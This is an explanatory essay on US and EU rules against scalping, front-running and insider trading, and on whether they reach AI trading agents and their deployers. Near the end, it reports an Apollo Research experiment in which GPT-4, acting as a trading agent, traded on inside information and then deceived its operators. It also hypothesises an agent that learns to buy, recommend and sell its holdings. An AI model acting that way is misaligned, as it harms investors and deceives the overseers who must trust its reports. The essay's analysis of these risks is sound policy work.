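A publisher outside the Advisers Act is still subject to the securities fraud laws that apply to everyone. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that a half-truth violates the part of the SEC's main anti-fraud rule that covers misleading statements, but pure silence does not. Someone with no fiduciary duty can therefore say nothing about his position, but if he does speak about it, he must not leave a false impression. Prosecutors or the SEC usually also have to prove a guilty state of mind.

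The SEC has used these laws against scalping. It alleged that Mark Melnick, who hosted a webcast for traders, traded more than 100 times around market rumours that he passed on to a large online following. The law firm Foley & Lardner pointed out that the SEC never alleged he was an investment adviser, so the scalping case did not rest on a fiduciary duty. Melnick settled. His case is easier than one about honest advice because it involved rumours.

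A larger case concerns Edward Constantinescu and other stock traders who together had nearly 2 million followers on social media. Prosecutors allege that they made $114 million by promoting stocks while misstating their own positions. According to Bloomberg Tax's *Fraud Enforcement at Stake in Influencers' Pump-and-Dump Appeal*, they implied that they were holding shares they were selling or planning to sell. The trial judge dismissed the charges because, in his view, the followers had lost only useful information, which is not property. In October 2025 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, reversed the dismissal and sent the case back without deciding whether anyone was guilty.

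One defendant, Perry Matlock, argues on a website about the case that the indictment identifies no false statement about any company or its shares. That may be true, but it is a weak defence if the followers cared what the traders were doing with their own money. A trader with a reputation for skill gives followers a reason to buy when he says "I'm still holding", and he misleads them if he is selling.

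The Supreme Court has also made it less important whether followers lost money. In *Kousisis v. United States* (2025), it held that a fraud is complete once someone hands over money because of a material lie, even if the liar did not intend economic harm. According to the law firm Dechert, the Court has since ruled unanimously in *Sripetch v. SEC* that the SEC can recover unlawful profits without proving that investors suffered a loss. Moore's complaint that no client had lost money would now fail in more settings than it did in 1963.

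### Andrew Left

The criminal case against Andrew Left tests how much a speaker with no clients must disclose about his trading plans. Prosecutors charged him in July 2024. On June 1, 2026, a jury convicted him on 13 counts and acquitted him on four. One conviction was for running a fraudulent scheme, and the other 12 were for individual acts of securities fraud.

His trade in the chipmaker Nvidia in November 2018 resembles the last row of the 20,000-share table. The details come from *Founder of Citron Research Found Guilty of Scheming to Manipulate Stock Market*, by the U.S. Attorney's Office, Central District of California. Left bought options that would pay off if the shares rose within three days. Then he announced on Twitter that his firm, Citron, "buys $NVDA" and expected the price to reach $165 before it fell to $120. The shares were at about $143.64. Less than two hours later he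 sold everything he had bought before the tweet, for a profit of at least $960,000. The shares were then at $150 to $151, about a third of the way to his target. They closed at $154 that day and fell to $144 the next.

Left's tweet disclosed that he had a position in Nvidia, but not how soon he would sell. Citron's disclaimer warned that Citron may trade at any time, but prosecutors argued that "may" is misleading from someone who knows that he will. According to Institutional Investor, the jurors asked for more information about the disclaimer during the trial.

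Carson Block, who runs Muddy Waters, objects to the judge's instruction that jurors consider whether Left should have disclosed that he intended to close his positions. Block argues that the idea comes from a Supreme Court decision about companies' registration statements, and that Left had filed no such statement and owed his Twitter followers no fiduciary duty. He is right on both facts, but the ban on half-truths does not depend on a fiduciary duty, so the real dispute is over what an ordinary reader takes from "Citron buys". A reader could reasonably infer that Citron thinks the shares are cheap, but it is less clear that they could infer Citron will still hold them that afternoon.

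Other evidence against Left did not depend on such inferences. After calling one company a fraud on television, he said he had closed only a "small size" of his position, though he had closed most of it earlier that day. The verdict does not make clear how much else an adviser must reveal if it avoids lies of that kind. Kerrisdale Capital, another short seller, responded to the indictment by inviting readers to assume it had shorted "lots and lots" of any stock it criticised and would buy lots back straight after publishing. This blanket warning is probably safe for Kerrisdale, but readers of a particular report learn nothing from it about the trade behind that report.

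The conviction may not be final. The jury filled in an outdated form that included a charge that was not part of the trial, lying to a federal agent, and Left asked for a mistrial, according to Bloomberg Law's *Short Seller Left Seeks Mistrial Over 'Unusual' Courtroom Error* (2026). In late August he was awaiting sentencing, set for August 31, and planned to appeal.

### The European rules

Article 12(2)(d) of the European Union's Market Abuse Regulation (Regulation 596/2014) directly prohibits scalping. It bars people from taking a position, voicing an opinion and then profiting from that opinion, unless they simultaneously disclose their conflict of interest to the public "in a proper and effective way". The rule applies to anyone with regular or occasional access to the media, including electronic media, whether or not they have clients. A court applying it therefore doesn't have to decide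 whether Schwarzmann was an adviser or whether Left told a half-truth, as an American court would.

Left had told the public that he owned Nvidia, but the article does not say whether disclosing "that conflict of interest" includes disclosing a plan to sell within hours. A regulator could well argue that it does, since the conflict comes mostly from the plan. The article also applies only if the adviser profits from the opinion's effect. That clearly covers an agent that sells to its followers at $11.10, but it may not cover one that buys first and then holds for years.

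Article 20 applies whether or not the speaker profits. It requires people who produce or pass on investment recommendations to take reasonable care to present them objectively, and to disclose their interests and conflicts. A "recommendation" includes an opinion about an asset's present or future price if it is meant for the public or for distribution, so a published estimate that a share is worth $12 can count. The article covers professionals even when they only imply a proposal, but it covers other people only when they directly propose a particular investment decision.

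Delegated Regulation 2016/958 requires everyone it covers to disclose any relationship or circumstance that could reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity. Professionals must also say whether they have a net long or short position above 0.5% of the company's issued share capital. United Fruit had 8.73 million shares outstanding, so the threshold would have been 43,650 shares, and Schwarzmann's firm bought only 5,300. Only the general duty would have required it to disclose the purchase. The percentage of a company's shares that someone holds is a better measure of their control over the company than of how much they can earn by scalping.

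| Rule | Who must disclose | What | To whom | When |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advisers Act, after *Capital Gains* | Investment advisers | Trades in the recommended stock shortly before and after the advice, including a plan to sell | Clients | In time for their decision |
| US general anti-fraud laws | Anyone who makes a statement about a security | Whatever keeps the statement from misleading | Those who may rely on it | When speaking |
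| EU Article 12(2)(d) | Anyone who voices an opinion in the media and profits from its effect on a position already taken | The conflict of interest | The public | At the same time as the opinion |
| EU Article 20 | Anyone who produces or passes on investment recommendations | Interests and conflicts; for professionals, also net positions above 0.5% | Recipients of the recommendation | With the recommendation |

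These duties all arise when the adviser speaks, after it has already bought. The agent in the 20,000-share example could buy first, publish its position and its plan to sell along with its recommendation, and satisfy all four rules. If its followers still bought as many shares, they would pay as much as they would have without the disclosure. The disclosure would help them only if it led them to buy fewer shares or to wait until the agent had sold.

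## When must a human adviser wait, or commit in advance?

Under the *Capital Gains* decision, Schwarzmann could have kept buying stocks just before he recommended them, as long as he told his subscribers. A US brokerage firm has less freedom. Three FINRA rules control whether it may trade before its customers do or before it publishes its research, and telling the customer is often not enough to comply.

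### Trading ahead of a large order

Rule 5270, the front-running rule, can apply even if the person at the firm has non-public knowledge of only part of a block order, as long as they also know that the parties have agreed on the important terms or are about to. The firm can't trade when the block is only half done, because the information becomes public only when the entire block has traded and been publicly reported. The rule also covers derivatives, so the firm can't avoid it by buying options on the stock instead of shares.

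FINRA permits trades that the firm can show were unrelated to the customer's order. One way to show this is an information barrier, a set of controls that keeps one part of a firm from learning what another part knows. A trader whom the barrier keeps from knowing about the order can buy the same stock. The firm may also trade to correct a genuine error or to fill an earlier customer's order.

A firm may also trade to fill the block itself. For example, a client who wants 100,000 shares at once may ask the firm to supply them. When the firm trades to obtain those shares, it must minimise any harm to the client's price, avoid putting its own interests first and get the client's consent. That consent need not be explicit, because FINRA lets the firm send a letter explaining its practice and treat silence as agreement.

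In one case under the rule, a broker passed on information about coming block trades to other customers, who placed 111 orders ahead of them. According to *FINRA Suspends Broker for Sharing Block Trade Information*, the broker earned $127,549 in commissions on those orders. Institutional customers got worse prices in 35 instances, which cost them about $71,000 in total. FINRA suspended the broker for 18 months. The broker profited from commissions without needing a position in the stocks, so a deployer that earns money on every trade could have the same motive to let some users see what others are about to buy.

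### Trading ahead of the firm's own research

FINRA's *5280. Trading Ahead of Research Reports* comes closest to the 20,000-share example. Under this rule, a firm may not start, increase, reduce or sell off its own holding in a stock based on non-public advance knowledge of a research report's content or timing. A brokerage firm in the agent's place could not buy its 20,000 shares before publishing a report with the $12 estimate, so its followers would pay an average of $10.50 instead of $10.70. The rule has no exception for disclosure or customer consent.

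It also requires the firm to have procedures that limit what its traders can learn from its researchers, whereas Rule 5270 treats such an information barrier as one possible defence.

This works for two departments staffed by different people. It would work less well if the firm used the same AI model to write research and to trade. Even if the firm ran separate copies that couldn't see each other's files, both might read the same public news and reason in the same way. If so, the trading copy may well buy on Monday what the research copy recommends on Tuesday, and the followers would still pay the higher price even though no information had crossed the barrier.

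The rule also sets no minimum delay after publication. The trading desk can buy as soon as the report is public, because the knowledge in it is no longer secret. A firm that prepared its order in advance and placed it the moment the report came out would arguably still be trading on advance knowledge. A firm would be harder to fault if its system received the report only on publication and traded within a second. In either case, human readers would have no time to trade first.

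### Trading ahead of any customer

FINRA's *5320. Prohibition Against Trading Ahead of Customer Orders* protects smaller customer orders for shares that a firm accepts but doesn't fill immediately. Suppose a customer has asked to buy 500 shares at $10.05 or less, and the firm then buys 300 shares for itself at $10.02. The firm must immediately sell the customer 300 shares at $10.02 or less, so it can't keep the advantage of having traded first.

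If the firm instead pays $10.06, it owes the customer nothing, because the customer wasn't willing to pay that much. For most listed stocks priced at $1 or more, the firm has to beat the customer's limit by at least a cent. Otherwise it could buy ahead of every waiting customer by paying a tiny fraction of a cent more.

The main exception covers institutions and orders of at least 10,000 shares that are worth $100,000 or more. The firm may trade alongside these orders if it has explained the practice in writing, at account opening and every year afterwards, and has let the customer opt in to the rule's protection. Not responding counts as consent. FINRA relies on disclosure for the customers most likely to read it and negotiate, while someone buying 100 shares gets the protection automatically. The firm must still comply with Rule 5270 when handling a large order.

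If an information barrier keeps a trading unit from seeing a customer's order, the unit may continue to trade at prices that would have filled it. For listed stocks, a firm that separates its market-making desk in this way must describe the arrangement to customers in writing. Other exceptions cover errors, very small lots and purchases the firm makes only to pass on to a customer.

All three rules were in force at the end of November 2026, although FINRA is revising much of its rulebook. The latest change to Rule 5320, in December 2025, adjusted it to a new definition of a standard trading lot. Neither FINRA's October 2026 agenda nor the notices it had published by November 30 list a change to any of the three. The agenda does include a plan to streamline the research rules, which could eventually affect Rule 5280, as well as guidance on how FINRA's rules apply to AI tools.

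### Which customer goes first

These rules mostly stop a firm from putting itself or a favoured customer ahead of other customers. They don't settle who should go first when many customers want the same stock and the firm isn't trading it for itself. Rule 5320 requires brokers to have a written method for ranking pending orders and to apply it consistently. An investment adviser has a fiduciary duty to every client, so it can't simply serve the best-paying clients first.

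Suppose one model manages 1,200 accounts and decides that each should buy 100 shares of the $10 stock. As before, every 10,000 shares of buying raises the price by $0.10. If the model places the orders one at a time, the first account pays $10.00 a share and the last pays $11.20. If the stock turns out to be worth $10.60, the first 600 accounts make money and the last 600 lose money, even though they all received the same advice on the same day.

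Advisers commonly deal with this by combining the orders into one, so that every account pays the average price, here $10.60.

If the adviser can't get all the shares it wants, it also has to divide the shortage. In a pro rata allocation, each account gets the same fraction of what it ordered. The table shows what happens if the model stops buying when the price reaches $11.00, after 100,000 shares.

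| Method | First account | 600th account | Last account |
|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 100 shares at $10.00 | 100 shares at $10.60 | 100 shares at $11.20 |
| Combined | 100 shares at $10.60 | 100 shares at $10.60 | 100 shares at $10.60 |
| One at a time, stopping at $11.00 | 100 shares at $10.00 | 100 shares at $10.60 | None |
| Combined and pro rata, stopping at $11.00 | 83.3 shares at $10.50 | 83.3 shares at $10.50 | 83.3 shares at $10.50 |

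An adviser that can't combine orders, for example because its clients use different brokers, may use rotation, in which the clients who went last this time go first next time. Rotation is fair only if the trades are of similar size. Suppose the model reverses the order for its next recommendation, but each account buys only 10 shares of a similar stock. The first account saved $59.95 on the first trade, compared with the average price. Going last on the second trade costs it about 60 cents, because the price gap and the number of shares are both a tenth as large. An adviser that knows which of its recommendations will be large can therefore follow a perfect rotation and still favour whichever clients it likes.

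Combining orders is technically easy for an AI agent, but asking customers for permission makes it harder. Robinhood's built-in agents wait for approval by default, and 1,200 people won't all approve at the same moment. The agent could collect approvals until three o'clock and then place one order for everyone who has replied. Customers who reply later would still pay more, but they would at least have known the deadline.

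Combining the orders also removes a doubt about whether the front-running rule, FINRA Rule 5270, covers them. An order for 120,000 shares is plainly a block under the rule. It's less clear that 1,200 orders for 100 shares each would count as a block, though FINRA warns that trading ahead of smaller orders may break other rules.

However, a combined order allows cherry-picking, in which an adviser buys shares first and decides later which client they were for. The adviser can then give them to a favoured client if the price has risen, or to someone else if it has fallen. Under the rule described by FINRA (2026), a broker may not knowingly help an adviser depart from the percentage split the adviser intended at the time of the trade, or divide the shares according to how the price has moved since.

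Until November 16, 2026, a senior person at the brokerage firm also had to approve any split that arrived after the day of the trade. FINRA dropped this requirement because it caught little. Most instructions arrive the same day and never needed approval, and a reviewer can't detect cherry-picking from a single late allocation because it shows up only as a pattern over many trades. This argument is reasonable, but much still depends on the adviser's intention at the time of the trade, which an outsider can't see. A model could record its intended split before placing the order, in a log that nobody could alter afterwards.

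### Trading plans under Rule 10b5-1

Fixing a decision before learning something useful is also the idea behind the SEC's Rule 10b5-1 on insider trading. A trade counts as insider trading if the person making it was aware of important secret information at the time and had a duty not to exploit it, even if they would have traded anyway to pay for a house. A chief executive nearly always knows something that the market doesn't, so without some exception she might rarely be able to sell safely.

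The rule's current text, eCFR's *Trading “on the basis of” material nonpublic information in insider trading cases*, gives her a defence if she committed to the trade before learning the information. She can sign a binding contract, instruct someone else to trade or adopt a written plan. Whichever she chooses, it must do one of the following:

- specify the amount, the price and the date, where the price can be a limit
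- include a written formula, algorithm or computer program that determines them
- leave the decisions to someone else, who must not have the inside information, and give her no further influence over them

Larcker, Quinn and Tayan, in *Gaming the System*, reproduce a typical plan. In 2006 the chairman of Datalink arranged to sell up to 120,000 shares over a year. His broker could sell up to 30,000 a month, but only in the first ten business days and at $3.00 or more a share.

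The executive must then follow the plan. She can't hedge against it, and if she changes the amount, price or timing, she has ended the old plan and started a new one. The same applies to changes in a computer program that affect any of these. If an AI agent carried out the plan, switching to a newer version of the model could count as adopting a new plan, even if the written instructions stayed the same.

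### How executives abused the plans

For its first two decades, the rule had no waiting period, so an executive could adopt a plan in the morning and sell shares that afternoon. The SEC did not require companies to publish the plans. Executives filed the forms that gave adoption dates almost entirely on paper, and the SEC destroyed the paper forms after 90 days. Each plan was therefore like a sealed forecast that hardly anyone could check later.

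Jagolinzer (2009) reported early evidence of problems with these plans in *SEC Rule 10b5-1 and Insiders' Strategic Trade*. Executives' sales under the plans tended to come after a company had done well and before it did badly. They were also better timed than the sales of colleagues who didn't use plans, the opposite of what we would expect if plan users were trading without inside information.

Larcker and colleagues later obtained adoption dates for 20,595 plans with sales between January 2016 and May 2020. About 39% of the plans started trading within 60 days of adoption. When the first sale came within 30 days, the stock did 2.5% worse than others in its industry over the following six months. When it came between 30 and 60 days, the stock did 1.5% worse, and after 60 days the pattern disappeared. About half the plans were for a single sale, and the stock tended to fall after that sale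 however long the executive had waited.

These averages can't show that any particular executive cheated. *Insider Trading After the 2022 Rule 10b5-1 Amendment* (Kim, Kim and Rajgopal, 2025) also cites some contrary evidence from Fich, Parrino and Tran, who found that sales under the old plans were generally less opportunistic than sales outside them. But the link between short waits and later losses is hard to explain unless some executives already knew bad news was coming when they adopted their plans.

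Executives could also exploit the right to cancel. Suppose a stock trades at $10, and an executive adopts one plan to sell at $9 and another to sell only at $12. If she learns good news is coming, she cancels the first plan and waits for $12. If the news is bad, she lets the first plan run. She had no inside information when she adopted the plans, but she uses it to choose between them. The SEC's *Insider Trading Arrangements and Related Disclosures* (2022) describes this practice as one reason for reform.

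### The 2022 reform

The SEC added a cooling-off period between adopting a plan and making the first trade. Directors and senior officers must wait 90 days or until two business days after the company files its results for the quarter in which they adopted the plan, whichever is later, up to a maximum of 120 days. Other people must wait 30 days, and the company doesn't have to wait. The SEC also banned most overlapping plans and limited people to one single-trade plan a year. When they adopt a plan, directors and officers must certify that they have no inside information, and companies must report each quarter which directors and officers have adopted or ended a plan.

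The waiting period is meant to give the market time to learn what the executive knew when she adopted the plan, before she can trade. It is tied to quarterly results because they are the most predictable kind of secret. The 90-day minimum covers mergers, resignations and other news that doesn't follow the calendar. The SEC had proposed 120 days for everyone in this group, but companies and law firms objected that executives would stop using plans. The SEC acknowledged that the research did not establish an exact number.

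The reform changed when executives sell. According to Kim and colleagues, the share of plan sales made within 90 days of adoption fell from 31.1% to 1.7%. It is less certain whether executives also stopped profiting from what they knew. Kim and colleagues found that plan sales became worse predictors of falling prices, but this could be merely because investors stopped treating such sales as a bad sign. However, the sales also moved prices less on the day of the trade, before the public knew about them, which suggests that they contained less information.

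*Regulatory Reform and Opportunistic Insider Trading* (2025), which covers 158,000 sales, reached a different conclusion. It confirmed that the reform closed the loopholes but found no decline in executives' abnormal returns. Some executives may have improved their behaviour before the rule changed, and others may have moved their well-timed sales to just beyond the new limits. Honigsberg and Jackson (2026), in *Interpreting the Effects of Rule 10b5-1 Reform*, add that companies were tightening their own trading policies in the same years, so any improvement may not be entirely due to the rule. The evidence that a waiting period stops quick trades is much stronger than the evidence that it stops informed ones.

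A remaining weakness is that executives can cancel their plans. Kim and colleagues found that stock prices tended to rise after cancellations, which suggests that some executives still cancel when they expect good news. A plan limits how much an executive can sell but doesn't commit her to selling. Similarly, an AI agent that could quietly withdraw forecasts before their release date could commit to several and let the public see only the one that came true.

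### Why the remedies differ

The law tends to rely on disclosure when the person at risk still has a decision to make. If Schwarzmann had disclosed that he owned United Fruit stock, his subscribers could have decided not to buy, or to buy a week later. Banning him from trading would also have protected them, but it might have driven out advisers who invest their own money in what they recommend.

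A customer who has placed an order with a broker has already decided to trade, so telling her that the broker bought first does not improve the price she pays. The broker knows about the order only because she placed it, so there is little reason to let the broker profit from that knowledge. A rule that makes the broker wait, or give her the better price, takes nothing useful from the market. Research reports are a harder case, because readers can still choose whether to buy. Rule 5280 makes the firm wait anyway, which is stricter than what the Supreme Court required of Schwarzmann.

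Disclosing and waiting both work poorly for a chief executive who wants to sell her shares. She can't disclose a secret merger to justify the sale, and if she had to wait until she had no inside information, she might not be able to sell until she retired. If she commits to a trade in advance, she can carry out a decision she made when she knew less.

A deployer that trades for itself while its agent handles thousands of customers' orders is in a similar position, since it will nearly always know about some order that hasn't yet reached the market. It could commit to its own trades in advance, as the executive does. The waiting period could be far shorter than 90 days, because knowledge of a customer's order usually loses its value within days of the trade. But the deployer would have to give up the right to cancel. Otherwise, it could schedule trades in a hundred stocks and cancel all except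 those in stocks its customers were about to buy.

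## Do these rules reach an AI agent and the firm behind it?

FINRA's rules on trading ahead apply to brokerage firms and the *Capital Gains* duty applies to investment advisers, and an AI agent can't be either. *Designing Loyalty* (2026), a policy brief by Genasci Smith, Wu and King from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), explains that the law treats software as an instrument of the person using it, and that software has no assets to pay a judgment. Any duty therefore has to fall on a company, but for some of these products it is hard to tell which one.

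### Who is the adviser?

Under the Advisers Act, an investment adviser is someone in the business of advising others about securities for compensation. A broker is in the business of carrying out securities transactions for others. According to the law firm Debevoise's client memo *Agentic AI in Retail Investing* (2025), a company that develops or operates an agent for placing other people's trades could be a broker, depending on what the agent does. If the agent generates investment advice, the company might have to register as an adviser.

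Coinbase settled this for its own service by registering Coinbase Advisors, which owes its clients a fiduciary duty and must make the disclosures that *Capital Gains* requires. Robinhood is a registered broker but says that hosting an agent is not giving advice. Under the SEC's Regulation Best Interest, brokers must disclose conflicts and put a retail customer's interest first, but only when they recommend something. If Robinhood is right, it has no duties to customers under that rule for what an outside agent suggests.

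Robinhood's position is fairly strong for outside agents, since the customer picks the agent and another company runs it, but weaker for the agents inside its own app. "Buy $200 of Ford stock" is an ordinary order, whoever types it in. But a customer who asks the built-in agent to find little-known companies in the AI supply chain and buy them has left the choice of stocks to software that Robinhood selected and supplied. A human broker who picked those stocks would clearly be recommending them.

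Robinhood might need to register as an adviser for some uses of the built-in agent. The Advisers Act excludes brokers whose advice is "solely incidental" to their brokerage business and who receive no special compensation for it. In 2019 the SEC said that a broker with unlimited discretion over a customer's account falls outside this exclusion. A customer who switches off approvals and tells the agent to pick stocks indefinitely has given away nearly unlimited discretion, though only over the money in a separate account. It is also unclear whether the fee for the model's text is special compensation for advice or a charge for software.

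The provider of an outside agent is the hardest to classify. Its subscription fee is compensation, but it sells a general-purpose assistant. In a 1987 release that lawyers still rely on, the SEC's staff treated someone as being in the business of advice if he gave specific advice about securities on more than rare, isolated occasions. A popular chatbot probably does that every minute. Applied literally, this test would make most large AI developers investment advisers, which is a good reason to doubt that the SEC would apply it that way. Brian Daly, who heads the SEC's investment management division, acknowledged in February 2026 that it was unresolved whether AI tools might count as investment advice or require registration, according to Vigilant's *SEC Director of IM Discusses AI in Investment Management* (2026).

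### What counts as advice, and when it becomes personal

The Advisers Act covers advice about the value of securities as well as advice about whether to buy them, so the agent's $12 estimate could qualify even without a recommendation to buy. Choosing stocks for a client's account also counts as advice, even if the agent tells the client nothing.

However, the Act doesn't cover advice about things that aren't securities, such as dog toys and, in the SEC's view, bitcoin. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, is the main regulator for recommendations of ordinary goods. Its endorsement guidelines call for disclosing connections that might affect how much weight people give a recommendation. Genasci Smith and colleagues think these guidelines should in theory apply to agents, but note that the FTC's AI cases so far have mostly concerned companies that exaggerated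 what their products could do.

Under *Lowe*, a deployer that does advise on securities may still claim the exclusion for publishers of impersonal advice. The crypto agent aixbt, which posts the same text for everyone, would have a reasonable claim if it covered shares, but an agent that reads a customer's balances before answering would not. A chatbot that a thousand people ask about Ford falls in between. It may give them all nearly the same answer, as a newsletter would, but each answer arrives on demand in a private conversation, perhaps after the customer has mentioned her savings and her mortgage. Once the chatbot uses those details, it's hard to see how it still resembles a newsletter. Even an agent that gives only impersonal advice has trouble meeting the requirement of regular publication if it posts whenever news breaks, because it is timing its advice to market events.

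Debevoise warns that a registered firm relying on one generic prompt for all clients would probably breach its duties, because it has to consider each client's finances and goals. An unregistered provider could lose the exclusion by considering them, which gives it an incentive to lower its legal risk by giving users worse advice.

### Whose knowledge and intent count?

Under *Capital Gains*, the SEC doesn't have to prove that an adviser meant to deceive anyone. It usually does have to prove intent for people who are not advisers, and that is harder when they act through an AI agent.

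Manabat's *Artificial Insider* describes an experiment by Apollo Research in which GPT-4, deployed as a trading agent and put under pressure, traded on inside information and then deceived its operators about it. Suppose an agent that posts public recommendations learned in a similar way to buy an asset, recommend it and then sell, without any employee having planned it. The agent isn't a person who can have a guilty mind, and the firm's employees didn't know what it was doing. In a civil case, the SEC could argue that the employees were reckless because they saw the risk and let the agent run. That argument works best against a deployer that monitored its agent, even though deployers that monitor should face less liability than those that don't.

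Registered firms have less room to plead ignorance, because they have a separate duty to supervise. Debevoise says there is no "GenAI made me do it" defence. The Dutch markets regulator, the AFM, takes the same view in *AI in Capital Markets* (2026), saying that firms remain fully accountable for their systems, including models that keep learning. But the AFM also wants supervisors to define clear accountability standards before trading agents operate at scale, which suggests it doesn't think the present ones are clear enough.

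An agent's provider may be able to see what its users are about to buy. In *United States v. O'Hagan* (1997), a lawyer traded on a takeover planned by a client of his firm. The Supreme Court held that someone commits fraud by trading on confidential information in breach of a duty to its source. So a provider that traded ahead of its users might be liable if it owed them such a duty. Under an SEC rule, agreeing to keep information confidential is enough to create one. A provider that promised confidentiality in its terms or privacy policy could therefore be liable, whereas one that reserved the right to use customers' data for its own business would have a decent defence.

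The table applies the American rules to advice about shares.

| Who runs the agent | Must it disclose a conflict? | Is there a rule against trading ahead of users? |
|---|---|---|
| Registered adviser | Yes, as a fiduciary | Mainly disclosure, plus limits on misusing clients' information |
| Broker, with its own built-in agent | Yes, when it makes a recommendation | Yes, FINRA's rules |
| Broker, hosting an outside agent | Only for the broker's own recommendations | Yes, for the broker's own trades |
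| Provider of the outside agent | Unclear, since it may or may not be an adviser | No FINRA rule; depends largely on its promises of confidentiality |
| Publisher of impersonal posts | Only as far as needed to avoid misleading statements | No specific rule |

The fourth row shows the largest gap. An outside provider may know more about customers' plans than the broker does, but the three rules on trading ahead don't apply to it because it isn't a FINRA member.

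### The rule the SEC proposed and withdrew

In July 2023 the SEC proposed a rule on conflicts of interest in what it called predictive data analytics. It would have applied whenever a broker or adviser used technology to predict or guide investors' behaviour while dealing with them. That included chatbots and the coloured prompts in a trading app.

A firm would have had to determine whether the technology took the firm's interest into account, and whether this put that interest ahead of the investor's. If so, the firm would have had to eliminate the conflict or neutralise its effect, for instance by removing the firm's revenue from the factors a model used. It would also have had to test the technology, write down its procedures and keep records. Disclosing the conflict would not have been enough, because the SEC reasoned that these systems interact with investors too often, and in ways too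 complex, for a written warning to do much good.

That would have covered a deployer that tuned its agent to generate trades or to promote stocks the deployer held. It's less clear that it would have covered the plain version of the 20,000-share example, where the advice is honest and the followers lose $20,000 only because the deployer bought first. Changing the model would not prevent that loss. The rule also applied only to brokers and advisers, so an AI developer that was neither could have ignored it.

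The SEC withdrew the proposal on June 12, 2025, along with thirteen others. It gave no specific reason, saying only that it did not intend to finish these rules and would issue a new proposal if it decided to act. The withdrawal probably reflected both critics' objections and a change in the SEC's majority, which by then included two commissioners who had voted against the proposal in 2023. Critics had complained that the definition of technology was broad enough to include a spreadsheet, that brokers and advisers already had duties about conflicts, and that the SEC was abandoning its usual approach of letting investors consent to a conflict once they knew about it. The first complaint was fair. The second is right about registered firms but doesn't address anyone else.

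### The case for leaving the rules alone

SEC chairman Paul Atkins has since made a general argument against special rules for AI in *Remarks by Chairman Atkins on AI Innovation, Capital Markets, and Regulatory Flexibility*. He places AI in a line of tools that includes the telegraph, the ticker tape and the electronic order book, and thinks it is a mistake to assume that AI needs an entirely new regime. Firms remain responsible for the results of the tools they deploy and for telling investors how they use them. The SEC won't dictate which models firms use, because a rule written around today's technology would become outdated.

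FINRA takes the same position. Ruppert calls its rules "technology neutral" and says they still apply when member firms use generative AI. His observations on agents create no new requirements, but he lists risks, including badly designed reward functions that lead an agent to make decisions that hurt investors, and chains of reasoning that are hard to audit.

The *Capital Gains* test works as well for a language model's recommendations as for a person's, and the SEC has already applied old rules to an algorithm without needing one written for AI. In 2020 it charged the hedge fund manager BlueCrest with failing to tell clients that a trading program was managing much of their money and doing worse than the firm's human traders. BlueCrest had moved many of its best traders to a private fund for its own partners and employees, which created a conflict of interest between the firm and its clients.

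But neutrality about technology doesn't settle who is a broker or an adviser, and the principle that "firms" are responsible helps only after somebody has decided which companies count. Atkins's own historical example supports this point. In the late 1990s the SEC let electronic trading systems develop under case-by-case letters, then wrote a regulation defining them. He favours something similar for blockchain software, including reviewing the definitions of broker and dealer, and cites an April 2026 staff statement on when the software people use to prepare trades requires broker registration. An equivalent statement for AI agents would answer much of what is now unclear without requiring an entirely new regime.

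On June 23, 2026, a group of House Democrats led by Bill Foster and Brad Sherman sent Atkins 13 questions about agents that trade and asked for answers by July 31. They wanted to know when an agent's developer would have to register as a broker or adviser, and whether a customer's choice of an outside agent relieves the broker of any duties. They also asked whether those who provide or control agents must act in the user's best interest and disclose conflicts, and what rules limit developers' use of customers' portfolio data. They urged the SEC to revisit the issues in the withdrawn proposal, and raised a concern that went beyond it, that training data might tilt a model towards certain companies or products without anyone at the deployer choosing this. They did not ask whether a deployer may trade before its agent gives advice.

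Atkins had published no reply by August 13, according to the elmerdata.ai blog post *Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?* (2026), and none seems to have appeared since. His staff have said a little more. In January, Daly said that advisers could use AI to help decide how to vote clients' shares, but that models able to carry out their own recommendations should not replace human judgment, according to Bloomberg Law's *SEC Official Says Investment Advisors Can Use AI for Proxy Votes* (2026). By October, the division was telling advisers not to wait for guidance on AI, according to The Professions Cloud's *The SEC Says Don't Wait for AI Guidance* (2026). That advice is reasonable for a firm that knows it is an adviser, but less useful to one that is unsure.

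European regulators have mostly taken the same approach. The European Securities and Markets Authority said in 2024 that investment firms using AI with retail clients must still act in those clients' best interest, and Britain's Financial Conduct Authority said in 2025 that it didn't plan extra rules for AI. In finance, the EU AI Act's special requirements for high-risk uses cover credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance, but not investment advice. AFM worries that general-purpose AI tools may look authoritative to retail investors who have none of the protections of regulated advice. Europe has one advantage over the United States: a regulator can enforce the European ban on scalping against an agent's deployer even if the deployer isn't an adviser, and the ban's wording doesn't mention intent.

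### A duty of loyalty for developers and deployers

Genasci Smith and colleagues propose making developers and deployers fiduciaries by statute. They don't think disclosure is enough, because a customer who delegates a task never sees the options the agent rejected. They also don't expect courts to impose fiduciary duties without a statute, because ordinary agency law requires the customer to control the agent's actions directly, and an AI company's customers don't have that control.

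Their duty of loyalty has at least four parts:

- disclose commercial relationships that could influence the agent, such as referral fees
- don't steer users towards the company's own products or partners in ways that materially undermine the users' interests
- use data from the agent's work only to carry out the user's instructions, unless the user gives informed consent to something else
- get the user's explicit consent before certain high-stakes actions, or in sensitive fields such as finance

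The third would do the most to prevent trading ahead. The brief compares an agent's operator to a lawyer who trades stocks on what a client has told him, which breaches his duty even if the client isn't harmed. Under that standard, a provider couldn't read its users' plans and buy first, and a vague clause in its terms of service wouldn't excuse it. The second part is less helpful, because a stock the deployer owns is not the deployer's own product, and recommending it may be good advice.

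The consent requirement would fit poorly with how people use these products. The proposal doesn't call for a human to approve everything an agent does, but it names financial services as a field where consent should come before the action. Robinhood lets customers turn approvals off, and its planned Loops would trade on standing instructions. If setting up a Loop counts as consent, the requirement adds little, but requiring approval for every trade would defeat the purpose of Loops.

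The duty would apply only when an agent acts for a user with delegated authority, and only within that task. This limit follows the US pension law of 1974, which makes a company a fiduciary only to the extent that it performs certain functions. The narrow scope means a developer wouldn't owe loyalty to everyone who asks its chatbot a question. But the duty also wouldn't cover people who read an agent's public posts and then trade for themselves, as the followers do in the 20,000-share example. Nor would it determine which of 1,200 users should buy first, since the agent would owe loyalty to each of them.

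The authors don't expect private lawsuits to enforce the duty well, because an agent that books a slightly more expensive hotel costs each user very little, and the user won't find out. They propose that companies report serious incidents to the FTC and give agents verifiable identities, so that a bank or a shop could tell an agent from its user and see what the user had authorised.

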